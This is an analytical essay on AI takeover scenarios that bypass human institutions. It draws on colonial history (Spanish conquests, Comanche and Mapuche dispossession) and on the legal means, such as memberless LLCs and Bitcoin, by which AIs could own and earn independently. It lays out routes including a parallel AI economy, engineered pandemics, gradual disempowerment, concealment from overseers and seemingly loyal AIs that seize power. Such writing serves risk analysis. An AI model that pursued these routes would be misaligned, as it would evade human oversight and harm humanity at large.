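# AI takeover without capturing existing institutions

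## What prevailing without capturing institutions means

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over what happens to humanity, against human wishes or without human consent. Writers on the subject often picture an AI seizing existing institutions and then using them, for example by breaking into military networks, manipulating a government or rising to the top of a few very large firms. But an AI might also prevail without capturing any of these. It might build its own economy, release diseases, or do the work of human institutions so much more cheaply that those institutions stop deciding anything.

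These systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers and users did not intend. They need not want power for its own sake. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) restates the standard argument that power and resources help with almost any goal, so AIs with quite different aims would all have some reason to gather them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that current AIs use limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios, but treats this as evidence about component skills, which falls well short of showing that they could escape control altogether.

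Definitions of takeover differ on whether AIs must seize power. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, counts only cases in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with people on terms the AIs largely honour. The Singapore Consensus uses the broader idea of "loss of control", which includes people passively ceding control as well as AIs actively undermining it. The broader idea fits this question better, because an AI that outcompetes human institutions may never seize anything.

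### Capture, bypass and centralization

Capture means taking control of an existing institution and ruling through it, as Spain did in Mexico and Peru. The historian John Kicza describes in Washington State Magazine's *Resilient Cultures: A New Understanding of the New World* (2003) how colonial governors replaced the Aztec and Inca rulers but kept most of the government beneath them. Native elites continued to govern their communities, and most villagers seldom met a Spaniard. Tribute and labour service changed little after the conquest, and native officials still administered both.

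A bypass route is a way to prevail without controlling existing institutions. Colonial history has clear cases too, since settlers who bring their own farmers and government have little need to control native political offices. Kicza writes that colonists sought close relations with native societies that controlled a trade in furs or hides, but typically had no qualms about attacking societies without such a resource or driving them off their land. Dutch settlers around New Amsterdam, later New York, set out to eliminate their native neighbours.

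Centralization is the degree to which a society's decisions or essential services run through a few points. The Inca empire had centralized decision-making. A modern country may spread its political decisions among courts, parliaments and provinces and still depend on one electricity grid and a handful of cloud computing companies. Arguments about AI takeover tend to conflate centralized decision-making with centralized services, although an attacker would use them differently. It would try to take over decision-making, but it can either take over services or switch them off.

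### The argument from the Spanish conquests

The argument that centralization is a danger starts from how few Spaniards it took to conquer the Aztec and Inca empires. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) collected the numbers in an essay on the conquistadors as precedents for AI takeover. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies, so Spaniards made up little more than one percent of his force at most. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk by Kokotajlo, describes military takeover as largely a diplomatic process. The invader gets people to obey by becoming a more convincing claimant to rule than the rivals, and uses the allies gained from one battle to fight the next. This method works well against an empire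 because the invader only has to replace a ruler whom people already obey.

Spain had more trouble conquering peoples without an emperor. *The Starfish and the Spider*, Ori Brafman and Rod Beckstrom's book about leaderless organizations, popularized the contrast. *Aztec collapse* (2007), a blog post drawn from the book's opening chapter, contrasts the two years Spain needed to conquer the Aztecs and the Incas with the 200 years for which the Apaches held the Spanish off. *Nant'an* (2015), another blog post, credits Tom Nevins with the explanation that Apache society had no clear leader, hierarchy or headquarters, and that anyone who emerged as a leader could influence others only by example.

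These are popular retellings with suspiciously round numbers, but the pattern has better support elsewhere. Lumen Learning's *Indigenous Efforts Against Colonialism*, a textbook chapter, also says that nomadic peoples in general were harder to conquer, and that many of them, once they had horses, evaded Spanish rule for much of the colonial period. Kicza argues that settled societies were more vulnerable because they had succeeded in building dense, complex states. He adds that tribal societies decided by consensus and chose chiefs only for a time, so European colonists pressed them to name leaders with the authority to sign binding treaties.

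On this argument, a misaligned AI would start with few resources of its own, as Cortés did. If a society depends on a few central points, the AI would gain the obedience or services of millions of people by seizing any one of them, whereas it would have to take over a society of many independent parts piece by piece. Centralized human infrastructure might therefore make an AI takeover easier, and decentralizing it might be a defence.

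The history is disputable. Disease and native allies contributed a good deal to Spain's conquests, and many peoples who stayed outside Spanish rule still lost most of their population and land. A more basic objection is that the attacker may not resemble Spain, which wanted the Aztec and Inca centers for the tribute and labour they delivered and had far too few people in the Americas to organize either itself. An adversary with its own workforce and supplies and no interest in tribute would gain nothing from a center's existence, so breaking the center up would not deprive it of anything. It might still want to wreck the center, or fear its defensive capacity, but neither would mean that it wanted to rule through it. This objection depends on the bypass routes being workable. If none of them can work, a misaligned AI needs something to capture, as Cortés did.

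### Three routes

A parallel economy is production, trade and ownership run by AI systems alongside the human economy. In this scenario AIs earn money, buy or rent what they need, and put the proceeds into machines that make more machines, until their industry outweighs everyone else's. The physical side is the hard part, because it needs chips, power stations, mines and robots to maintain them, and at the start the AIs would have to buy most of these from human firms. Cheap robot labour would help a great deal. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run, and that the figure could fall below $1 once production scaled up. The AIs would not need to hold office or command an army, but the people who do would have to let the parallel economy grow.

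A biological attack bypasses institutions by killing the people in them. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, describes leading a small team that tried to work out whether AI could cause human extinction. The team started from the hypothesis that no scenario could be described in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The hypothesis held up for nuclear war, because people are too numerous and dispersed for it to kill everyone, but pandemics challenged it. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100 percent lethality. The main obstacle it saw was that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them some other way.

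Outcompeting human institutions is the slowest and least hostile of the three. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they cannot run without people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. As AI replaces people in these roles, people lose the leverage they had through votes and wages, and organizations that insist on human involvement lose ground to those that do not. Parliaments and companies could go on existing. The AIs would then in a sense be inside the institutions, which makes "bypass" an awkward description, but this still differs from capture because no AI has to take over an institution to use its authority. The institutions hand over their work a piece at a time, for ordinary commercial reasons, until the people in them have nothing left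 to decide.

### Two tests for every route

These routes can succeed only if the AI can sustain itself without the institutions it bypasses and those institutions cannot stop it. Much of the disagreement about AI takeover comes from people who focus on one of these conditions and give little attention to the other.

How demanding the first condition is depends on what the AI does to people. An AI that intends to kill everyone needs what Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, calls a self-sufficient AI population. She defined it in January 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a set of AI systems, with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AIs that wiped out humanity before reaching that point would also be destroying themselves. Nobody knows how far off it is. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*,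 Cotra and Lee could not agree on whether it is nearly imminent or may never happen. An AI that leaves people alive needs less. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly hold robust control of the world while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. A parallel economy could employ human electricians for decades, as long as no government or firm could order them all to stop work.

An AI can meet the second condition by hiding, by being too strong to fight, or by ensuring that few people want to stop it. Vermeer's team lists concealment among four requirements for an AI to exterminate humanity. The AI would have to persuade people to help it and hide its actions long enough to succeed. It would also need an objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, and the ability to carry on without human support. Gradual displacement doesn't require concealment.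 Kulveit and colleagues think people might notice the process and still fail to coordinate against it, because companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of the profit on influencing policy and public opinion.

Meeting one of the two conditions makes the other harder to meet. Mines, chip factories and power plants are large and visible, so an AI that waits until it can live without human suppliers gives governments years to notice the preparations and shut them down. An AI that strikes early, while it is still small and hidden, may win and then run out of spare parts.

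### Decisive strategic advantage and AI-enabled coups

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. No one could stop an AI with such an advantage, so it would meet the second condition. How large the lead must be is an open question. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion in an online reading group on Bostrom's book, started from the figure that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That is $10 trillion, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out would still be a modest fraction of world output. Another participant thought the requirement much too strong, because a project that took control of a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of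 the northern hemisphere, would not need to outproduce the rest.

That reply relies on capture. An AI that forgoes capture has to grow its own strength instead of taking someone else's, so the bypass routes seem to require a larger lead. The Spanish conquests came up in the same discussion as an example of decisive strategic advantage, but one objection was that hostages, epidemics and local rebels accounted for much of the Spanish success. Christiano thought a small actor could jump ahead without theft if there were a sudden change in which resources matter. If research by AI abruptly went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thought this was not too likely.

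Takeover by AI is also distinct from a coup by people who use AI. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Rulers have always depended on the cooperation of many others, and such systems would remove that check. Such a coup is capture almost by definition, since the plotters want the state. It also requires AI that obeys the plotters, or at least seems to. Forethought notes that if the systems only seemed loyal, the coup might succeed only until the AIs took power from the plotters. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends measures such as buying military AI from several suppliers and letting no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. These measures protect the state from its own leaders, but they would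 do little about an AI that was not trying to take the state.

### Killing, disempowering and ruling

"Prevailing" can mean at least three things for the people on the losing side: they may die, live on without any say in what happens, or live under AI rulers who give orders and expect obedience. Spain ruled and so needed living subjects, whereas the settlers around New Amsterdam wanted their neighbours gone. An AI that didn't need human labour would have no particular reason to rule anyone, and might simply take the land, energy and materials that people need.

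Disempowerment without mass death is the easiest of these to overlook, because it could be comfortable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an endpoint at which humans remain numerous and prosperous but have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization, with no realistic means of ever regaining it. Handing a task to a machine does not meet the paper's definition of disempowerment as long as people can take the task back. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food and energy because AI systems outbid them.

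Even a violent takeover need not kill everyone. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then living would die in expectation, with a 25 percent chance of human extinction. Some would be killed to make the takeover easier, and others would die as a by-product of industrial expansion. He doubts that expansion would kill everyone, because keeping humans alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and an AI that cared about them even slightly might accept that delay. He puts the chance that an AI would care at least that much at perhaps 85 percent. A commenter who accepted the general structure of the argument could not go above 10 to 15 percent, so these estimates are best treated as evidence of how much informed people disagree.

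An AI could also kill enormous numbers of people without taking over. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. If the AI behind the attack still depended on human power engineers and chip makers, it would stop running when the grid failed, and the survivors would control the future.

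## How American peoples beyond Spanish rule lost population and land

Peoples such as the Apaches eventually lost most of their land, and many lost most of their population. Their earlier resistance to Spain supports the case for decentralization as a defence. Whether their losses count against that case depends on what defeated them, and people who draw lessons about AI from the conquistadors disagree even about what defeated the Aztecs and Incas.

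### Disease and the conquistadors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses Afonso de Albuquerque alongside the two more familiar conquerors. Afonso fought for Portugal in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had largely carried out a plan to seize the ports that controlled the region's trade, although his enemies had more cannons than he did in several battles. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with somewhat better technology and more experience of strategy and diplomacy can sometimes take over a very large region, and inferred that an AI would not need godlike powers to do the same.

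One commenter objected that the essay had left out the main cause, disease. Smallpox, measles, influenza and typhus had wrecked American societies, while Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and people there had long lived with many of the same diseases. On this view, the conquests are evidence about pandemics and provide little evidence of what a small and cunning group can do.

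The reply was that even if disease cut the strength of the Aztecs or Incas by 90 percent, invaders who had faced odds of 10,000 to 1 would still face 1,000 to 1, so their victory would still need explaining, and that Afonso had no help from disease. The commenter answered that a society loses strength faster than it loses people. If nine people in ten die, the chain of command breaks, nobody tends the crops, and the survivors, many of them blind or sick, can no longer act together. Another participant suggested that one side equated a 90 percent loss of population with a 90 percent loss of power, and the other with a loss of 99.9 percent or more.

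Both arguments assume a 90 percent loss of population, which is probably much too high for the conquests themselves. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with a Spanish expedition sent to arrest Cortés. After reading further, Kokotajlo noted that it broke out only after the emperor was dead and Cortés had fled the capital, and that it also killed Cortés's native allies. He put the loss at the time of the conquests nearer to half. That is comparable to the Black Death, which did not lead to bands of a few hundred adventurers conquering European kingdoms. The larger losses took generations. The historian David Jones points out in *Virgin Soils Revisited* (2003) that a decline of 2 to 3 percent a year is enough to remove 90 or 95 percent of a population within a century.

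Disease probably helped the conquistadors capture the Aztec and Inca empires, without being enough to explain their success. Jones suggests that the Aztec capital might have withstood smallpox better if the epidemic had not coincided with Cortés's siege. In Peru, an epidemic seems to have killed the emperor Huayna Capac and set off the civil war under way when Pizarro arrived, although historians dispute whether the disease was smallpox.

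Kokotajlo also guessed that disease played a larger and more direct part later on, by leaving too few native people to compete with the settlers who kept arriving. This explanation matters more for peoples without an emperor, because it does not depend on anyone capturing a ruler. The east coast of America might look different today if twenty times as many people had lived there when the colonists came.

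### How infection could travel ahead of Europeans

The historian Elizabeth Fenn writes in Commonplace's *Contemplating Contagion* (2008) that a contagious disease needs an infectious agent, susceptible people and connections between them. The connections determine whether a disease can spread ahead of the people who brought it. Smallpox usually incubates for about twelve days, during which an infected person feels well enough to travel. After the first infection, it could therefore spread without any European taking part. A trader could catch it in one town, walk for more than a week to another, fall ill there and infect his hosts, who would pass it to their own visitors.

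The chain of infection could also break. Smallpox has no animal host and its survivors become immune, so the virus lasts only by infecting new people. A wide stretch of empty country between two hostile peoples, or a war that ended trade, might stop it.

Jones accepts that diseases spread along existing Indian trade routes and moved faster than the conquistadors, and he thinks smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro. He also gives an example of disease spreading through a political hierarchy. In Fiji in 1875, news of a treaty with the British empire passed from the royal family to regional and then local leaders through a series of conferences, and measles spread with it. A centralized society may be at a disadvantage because its officials travel and meet on a schedule. But people without a common ruler also trade, raid, marry into other groups and flee from their enemies, and these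 contacts can also spread disease.

### How often it happened

The anthropologist Henry Dobyns believed that disease spread across most of the continent ahead of Europeans. In the 1930s Alfred Kroeber had compiled estimates of native populations at first contact, which totaled 8.4 million for the western hemisphere, including 900,000 in North America. Dobyns and others objected that epidemics had passed through many of these societies before any European arrived to count them. According to Jones, Dobyns estimated this uncounted loss at over 95 percent and raised the totals to 112 million for the hemisphere and 18 million for North America. In *Their Number Become Thinned* (1983), Dobyns argued that the smallpox that reached Mexico in 1520 spread through much of North America within a few years.

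This reasoning is nearly circular, because the high estimates of the original population depend on early pandemics, and the main evidence for those pandemics is the gap between the estimates and later counts. Decker (2017), in a review of *Beyond Germs*, writes that smaller studies largely discredited the "high counters" by showing that declines and recoveries varied by place and period. Archaeologists have since narrowed the range for North America to between 2 and 12 million, according to Jones, who still sees enormous problems with all of the estimates.

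Jones mainly criticizes the explanation that usually accompanies the large numbers. In 1976 the historian Alfred Crosby defined "virgin soil" epidemics as those that strike people with no previous contact with a disease, who are therefore almost defenceless against it. Later writers often shortened this to the claim that American Indians had "no immunity". Jones distinguishes two meanings combined in that phrase.

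People who had not caught smallpox or measles as children lacked antibodies against them. This made American peoples vulnerable, as it did unexposed people elsewhere. Iceland had too few people for smallpox to persist there, and when the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of some 50,000 Icelanders in a year. The evidence that American peoples also lacked genes that confer resistance is much weaker. Immunologists found that the Yanomami and other isolated Amazonian peoples mount normal immune responses to measles, though the Yanomami respond unusually to tuberculosis. Jones thinks that the genetic contribution is probably now unknowable, and that hunger, forced labour, war and flight may account for much of the epidemics' severity.

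Jones's best evidence is how much the losses varied. For many regions, the geographer Linda Newson compiled the ratio of population before contact to population afterwards. The ratio was 58 to 1 on the coast of Peru and 3.4 to 1 in the Peruvian highlands, so the coast lost about 98 percent of its people and the highlands about 71 percent. The Inca state had governed both. The highland region of Huamanga lost only 20 percent of its people between 1532 and 1570. Lack of previous exposure cannot explain these differences, because none of these people had been exposed to the diseases before. Still, a 71 percent loss is catastrophic, and Jones concedes that one could reasonably attribute the high losses found almost everywhere either to shared genes or to shared misery under colonization.

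Paul Kelton, in *Epidemics and Enslavement* (2007), applied a similar argument to what is now the southeastern United States. He held that European diseases had stayed fairly local there until the English trade in native slaves connected the region. After 1659 slave traders armed one people to raid the next, and the raids reached deep into the continent. Refugees crowded into compact, fortified villages for protection, which helped smallpox to spread. It broke out in Virginia in 1696 and over the next four years followed the trade routes to the Gulf Coast and the Mississippi valley. Influenza, measles, yellow fever and dysentery followed. Because the English demand for slaves had created these routes, the diseases could spread along them with few Englishmen present.

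Fenn finds this account of 1696 entirely convincing but doubts what Kelton says about the period before it. Kelton argues that no epidemic could have come from Mexico in the sixteenth century, partly because archaeologists have found no Mexican goods at southeastern sites. Fenn replies in Commonplace that a disease can spread through a chain of people without direct contact between the two ends, and without leaving any goods in the ground. She also thinks he dismisses genetic resistance too quickly. When Australian pest controllers released the myxoma virus among rabbits in 1950, it killed 99 percent of those it infected, but by 1957 many rabbits could survive even its worst strains. Campbell (2009), another reviewer of *Epidemics and Enslavement*, calls the claim about the earlier period contentious and somewhat speculative. The slave trade therefore explains the 1696 epidemic well, but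 it remains unclear whether there were earlier ones.

*Beyond Germs* (Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund, 2015) collects further cases against the idea that disease alone depopulated North America. Its contributors give more weight to wars, forced labour and the destruction of livelihoods. Kelton argues in his chapter that colonial violence did more than smallpox to depopulate the Cherokees. Decker finds the volume persuasive but insular, and wishes its authors had included demographers and specialists in infectious disease. The book weakens the claim that disease was always the dominant cause, but gives no reason to think it was a minor one.

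Researchers can directly test the timing of population loss in the Jemez province of northern New Mexico. Liebmann, Farella and colleagues (2016), in *Native American depopulation, reforestation, and fire regimes in the Southwest United States*, mapped 18 village sites with airborne lasers that can measure ruins through forest cover, and estimated the number of inhabitants from the volume of the buildings. They also dated the trees growing on the ruins, because a forest could not grow there while many people were using the land for timber and farming. Harvard Gazette's *New World devastation* (2016) reports that the population held up for about eighty years after Europeans first reached the region in 1539. Between 1620 and 1680, after the Spanish had established mission churches, it fell by 87 percent, from roughly 6,500 to fewer than 900. The article also reports that new trees took root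 in the villages between 1630 and 1650.

This is strong evidence against a great dying in the Jemez villages in the 1520s, but weaker evidence about what caused the later collapse. Matthew Liebmann, who led the work, attributes it to disease, but buildings and trees show only when people disappeared from a village, not whether the cause was smallpox, famine, flight or resettlement at a mission. He also argues that if the Southwest, one of the earliest places of contact, had not collapsed by 1610, an earlier collapse elsewhere in what became the United States is hard to defend. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one province, since parts of the Southeast had Spanish visitors at about the same time and an epidemic can strike one valley and miss the next.

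Genetic evidence does not settle the dispute over timing between Dobyns and his critics either. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas*, a review of genetic studies, describes an analysis of 200 ancient and modern mitochondrial genomes that found a fall of about 50 percent in the effective number of women around 500 years ago, apparently across all of North America. Effective population size is the number of breeding individuals that would account for the observed genetic variation, and it is usually well below the actual population. Another analysis in the review, based on the protein-coding genes of 50 people, dates a North American bottleneck to about 175 years ago.

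On balance, the early continental pandemics are unproven, and where archaeologists have looked most closely, they have found that populations collapsed later. But infection sometimes spread far ahead of colonial rule, and by the eighteenth century witnesses could record it.

### The smallpox epidemic of 1775–82

*Pox Americana* (Fenn, 2001) describes the best-documented case. Smallpox spread among soldiers and civilians around Boston and Quebec at the start of the American Revolutionary War, and later through the southern colonies. It reached Mexico City in 1779, possibly by way of New Orleans, and killed about 18,000 people there before the end of the year. It then spread north along the road to New Mexico, where it struck the Pueblo towns in 1780 and 1781.

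The epidemic continued past the limit of Spanish rule, a little beyond those towns. Fenn argues that the horse trade carried it further. Comanches traded with New Mexico and with their Shoshone relatives to the north, and the Shoshones traded and fought with the peoples of the northern Plains. An infected rider could travel several hundred miles before the fever began. By the autumn of 1781, Hudson's Bay Company traders on the Saskatchewan River were meeting sick people, and in 1782 smallpox was at York Factory, the company's post on Hudson Bay. The virus had travelled more than 4,000 kilometres from Mexico City in under three years, much of the way through country where no European governed anyone.

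Saukamappee, an old man who lived among the Piegan, a Blackfoot people, told the fur trader David Thompson how he had seen smallpox spread to them from the Shoshone. Piegan warriors had crept up on a Shoshone camp and found it strangely quiet, he said, and when they cut into the tents they saw only the dead and the dying. They took the best of the tents and goods home, and within days smallpox broke out among them. By his account, about a third of his own camp died, and some other camps had tents in which nobody survived.

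Fenn estimates that the whole epidemic killed more than 130,000 people, compared with perhaps 25,000 American soldiers who died in the Revolutionary War. Her figure is rough, especially for the Plains and the Northwest Coast, where she had to piece the epidemic together from traders' letters, native memories and the pockmarked faces that later explorers saw. The route between New Mexico and the Shoshones is also partly an inference from dates and trading habits. Still, the epidemic's general course is hard to explain unless native people carried the disease to one another.

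Dobyns was right that smallpox could cross a continent without European carriers. But in this case it spread with the help of horses, which had reached the northern Plains only within the previous few generations, and of a trade that colonial markets helped to sustain. The case is therefore little evidence of whether people on foot could have carried smallpox as far in 1520.

### What turned depopulation into possession

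A population that loses most of its members can grow again. *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) draws on repeated censuses of 238 surviving indigenous populations in Brazil. All of them had suffered extensive mortality during contact or soon afterwards, and most were growing within ten years. The study covered only peoples who survived, so it can't be used to estimate the odds of surviving. Land changes hands permanently only if someone else moves onto it and stays.

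The Comanches kept their land long after their population crashed. They came onto the southern Plains in the early 1700s and hunted bison on horseback. They lived in bands with their own leaders and had no capital. The historian Pekka Hämäläinen, in *The Comanche Empire* (2008), estimates that they numbered about 40,000 around 1780, more than the colonial populations of New Mexico and Texas combined. Spain could not rule them. It made peace with them in 1785 and 1786 and maintained it with regular gifts.

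By then smallpox had already hit them. Eastern Comanches told Spanish envoys in 1785 that the epidemic had killed two-thirds of their people. Yet the Comanches remained the strongest power on the southern Plains for another sixty years, raiding far into Mexico and replacing some of their dead with captives. Their survival counts against the view, held by the critic of the conquistador essay, that a loss on that scale destroys a society's ability to act. Perhaps a society of many separate bands could lose people without losing its chain of command. It also mattered that no one was ready to take their place, since Spanish Texas had only about 3,000 colonists.

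That changed in the nineteenth century. Bison numbers fell because of heavy hunting, competition for grass from huge horse herds, and a long drought that began in 1845. Travellers on their way to the California goldfields brought cholera in 1849. The Comanches could still make settlers abandon parts of the frontier during the American Civil War, but unlike Texas, they could not replace their losses. The population of Texas rose from about 213,000 in 1850 to 819,000 in 1870, by which time only a few thousand Comanches were left.

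In October 1867, at Medicine Lodge Creek in Kansas, Comanche leaders signed a treaty that assigned them a reservation in what is now Oklahoma but let them hunt on the plains south of the Arkansas River as long as there were enough bison. Bison soon became too scarce. Around 1871 tanners learned to make bison hides into industrial leather, and in 1872 the Santa Fe railway reached Dodge City, so hunters could ship hides east in bulk. By one contemporary estimate, white hunters killed more than three million bison on the southern Plains between 1872 and 1874.

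The army completed its defeat of the Comanches in the Red River War of 1874–75. The Comanches had no capital to capture, so the army attacked their food and transport. In September 1874 Colonel Ranald Mackenzie's cavalry surprised a large camp of Comanches, Kiowas and Cheyennes in Palo Duro Canyon. Very few people died, but the soldiers burned the lodges and winter stores, captured about 1,400 horses and shot more than a thousand of them. Hungry bands came in to the reservation over the winter, and the last large group surrendered in June 1875. About 1,500 Comanches remained. The bison and horses had been something like a central point of weakness, because everyone depended on them, although no chief controlled them.

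The Mapuche of southern Chile held out for longer and in greater numbers. They lived in independent kin groups and chose war leaders for particular campaigns. The Inca empire had failed to conquer them. In December 1598 the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor of Chile at Curalaba, and they then destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River or drove out their settlers. At Quillín in 1641 Spain agreed to treat the river as a frontier, an arrangement that, with interruptions, outlasted Spanish rule.

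The Mapuche suffered their worst epidemics early. Typhus in the 1550s and smallpox in the 1560s killed a large share of them, though nobody knows how large. The Chilean historian José Bengoa's starting figure of about a million people at the time of contact has the same weakness as Dobyns's. The Mapuche won their great military victory in 1598, after those epidemics, and lost their land almost three centuries later. Depopulation may have left them with fewer fighters, but it does not explain when they were defeated.

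By the 1860s the state across the river was now an independent Chile, which exported wheat and wanted more land to grow it on. From 1862 Colonel Cornelio Saavedra advanced the frontier by building lines of forts, behind which the government could survey and sell land. Soldiers burned the crops and took the cattle of Mapuche who fought back, and railway and telegraph lines followed the forts south. After victories over Peru, the army returned with modern rifles and considerable combat experience. It put down a general Mapuche rising in November 1881 and reoccupied the site of Villarrica, one of the towns lost after Curalaba, on the first day of 1883. Chile then had around 2.5 million people, while a 1907 census counted about 100,000 Mapuche.

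Argentina conquered the Mapuche and their neighbours on the Pampas and in northern Patagonia between 1878 and 1885. The official report on the main campaign listed about 1,300 warriors killed and more than 10,000 women and children captured. In Chile, the government granted the Mapuche about 3,000 separate reserves between 1884 and 1929. These totalled roughly half a million hectares, around a twentieth of what the Mapuche had held. Most of the rest went to the state, large landowners and settlers.

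### Where "bypass" is the wrong word

Settlers in Texas and southern Chile wanted land and had little need for native taxpayers. In that respect they were more like the Dutch around New Amsterdam than like Cortés. Their approach can fairly be called a bypass route in that they did not need to govern through an existing native center. But they did not simply go around native politics, and they had institutions of their own behind them. Congress, the Chilean treasury and two national armies contributed much to the two wars, both of which ended in conquest.

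Treaties make "takeover without capturing existing institutions" a less accurate description, because officials who found nobody able to sign for a whole people tried to create such a leader. In 1786 negotiations, Governor Juan Bautista de Anza of New Mexico insisted that the western Comanches choose a single leader to deal with him, and then supported the man they chose, Ecueracapa. At Medicine Lodge, the United States treated a handful of signatures as the consent of many bands, some of which had not attended. Creating a leader in this way resembles capture on a small scale, except that the outsiders first had to create the office they wanted to use.

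The United States later set aside its 1867 treaty with the Comanches and Kiowas, which required three-quarters of the adult men to approve any further sale of the reservation. Federal commissioners obtained an agreement in 1892 that the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf challenged as fraudulent and short of signatures. The government opened more than two million acres to settlers in 1901, and in 1903 the Supreme Court held in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could override the treaty. The Comanches thus went through negotiation, military defeat, administration by federal agents and finally settlement over their objections. Only the last step looks much like a bypass of existing institutions, and it depended on the earlier ones.

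Decentralization gave the Comanches and the Mapuche, who had no emperor, generations of independence, but it did not stop a much larger society from occupying their land once that society had the people, transport and motive. That occupation is the relevant precedent for an AI that has no need to rule.

Political decentralization seems to have made no consistent difference to how severely peoples suffered from disease. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* estimates the fall in effective population size over the last twenty generations for groups of related languages. The fall was 95.6 percent for Quechua speakers, whose language the Inca state had spread, and 98.9 percent for speakers of Tupi languages, many of whose ancestors lived in self-governing villages in Brazil. It was 83 percent for the Jê, who also had no empire. These are genetic estimates rather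 than counts of the dead, and they reflect slavery and war as well as infection, but nothing in them suggests that epidemics were deadly because a people had an emperor.

How people lived seems to have mattered more than how they were governed. The Mandans of the upper Missouri had no emperor, but when smallpox arrived in 1837 they were short of food, and cold rain had confined them to crowded lodges. According to Jones, these conditions left them highly exposed to the disease and poorly able to resist it, and they suffered terribly. The Navajos, who herded livestock across a wide area, grew steadily in number after Europeans arrived, while the neighbouring Hopis fared worse. Neither people had a central ruler, and Jones credits the difference to the Navajos' pastoral way of life, which adapted more easily to American settlement.

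## How AI systems could earn, own and hire on their own account

A misaligned AI trying to build its own economy would start without the banks, railways and national armies that supported the settlers who occupied Comanche and Mapuche land. It would need an income, a secure way to hold what it earned, computers to run on, and people or machines to do physical work. Early on, it would depend on a different human institution for each of these.

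### Income, property, computing power and labour

AIs already do work that people pay for, such as writing software, so income may be the easiest of these needs to meet. But the money normally arrives in a bank account, and banks have to establish who controls an account before opening it. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) argues that Bitcoin makes software less dependent on banks, because software can use it to do business without a bank or a financial tie to any particular person. The AI's suppliers would still have to accept Bitcoin, though, and most landlords and power companies want ordinary money.

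Being able to spend money is also different from legally owning it. Anyone who has the private key to a Bitcoin wallet can empty it, and an AI that lost its money this way could not sue the thief. To own a building or enforce a contract, an AI needs courts to recognize it as a legal party, or it needs a person or company that courts already recognize to act for it.

An AI depends on whoever runs the computers it uses. A cloud provider can end a contract or switch off a server, and an AI that runs through its developer's paid service works only as long as the developer allows. An AI that bought its own chips would no longer need the cloud provider, but it would still need a building, a power supply and replacement chips, which very few manufacturers make.

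An AI can direct people to do physical work, but somebody has to employ them. Robots would make an employer unnecessary, but they are not yet reliable enough. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) describes a trial in Shanghai in November 2026 in which two of the six robots did not perform well enough to be kept in service. Replacing everyone who keeps such a shop supplied and powered would be far harder.

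### Companies with no human members

Bayern's essay also proposed a way for software to gain the protection of the courts without any change in the law. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common American type of business whose members can set most of its rules in a private contract called the operating agreement. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member, signs an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a particular program's decisions, and then withdraws. If the company can lawfully continue without members, the program controls a legal person that can own property, make contracts and go to court.

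Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's reasoning in *Algorithmic Entities* and found the result alarming. LoPucki argued that software can lawfully have sole control of most types of company in most countries. Governments, particularly in the United States, could not identify such companies because they cannot tell who controls the companies they register. A ban by one government might achieve little, since companies can easily move their registration and jurisdictions compete to attract them. LoPucki predicted that companies controlled by software would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies controlled by people.

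One objection is that many American statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for some time, often 90 days. Bayern reads some of these rules as defaults that the operating agreement can override. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) answers the broader objection that courts would find some way to block the arrangement because it is too strange, because judges fear a robot takeover, or because the law exists to protect human rights. Other critics say that at least one person must keep the authority to change the agreement. In a post for the University of Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) replies that this authority might be a formality and that a contract could forbid its use. He sees little difference between a company with no members and one with thousands who can act only if they all agree.

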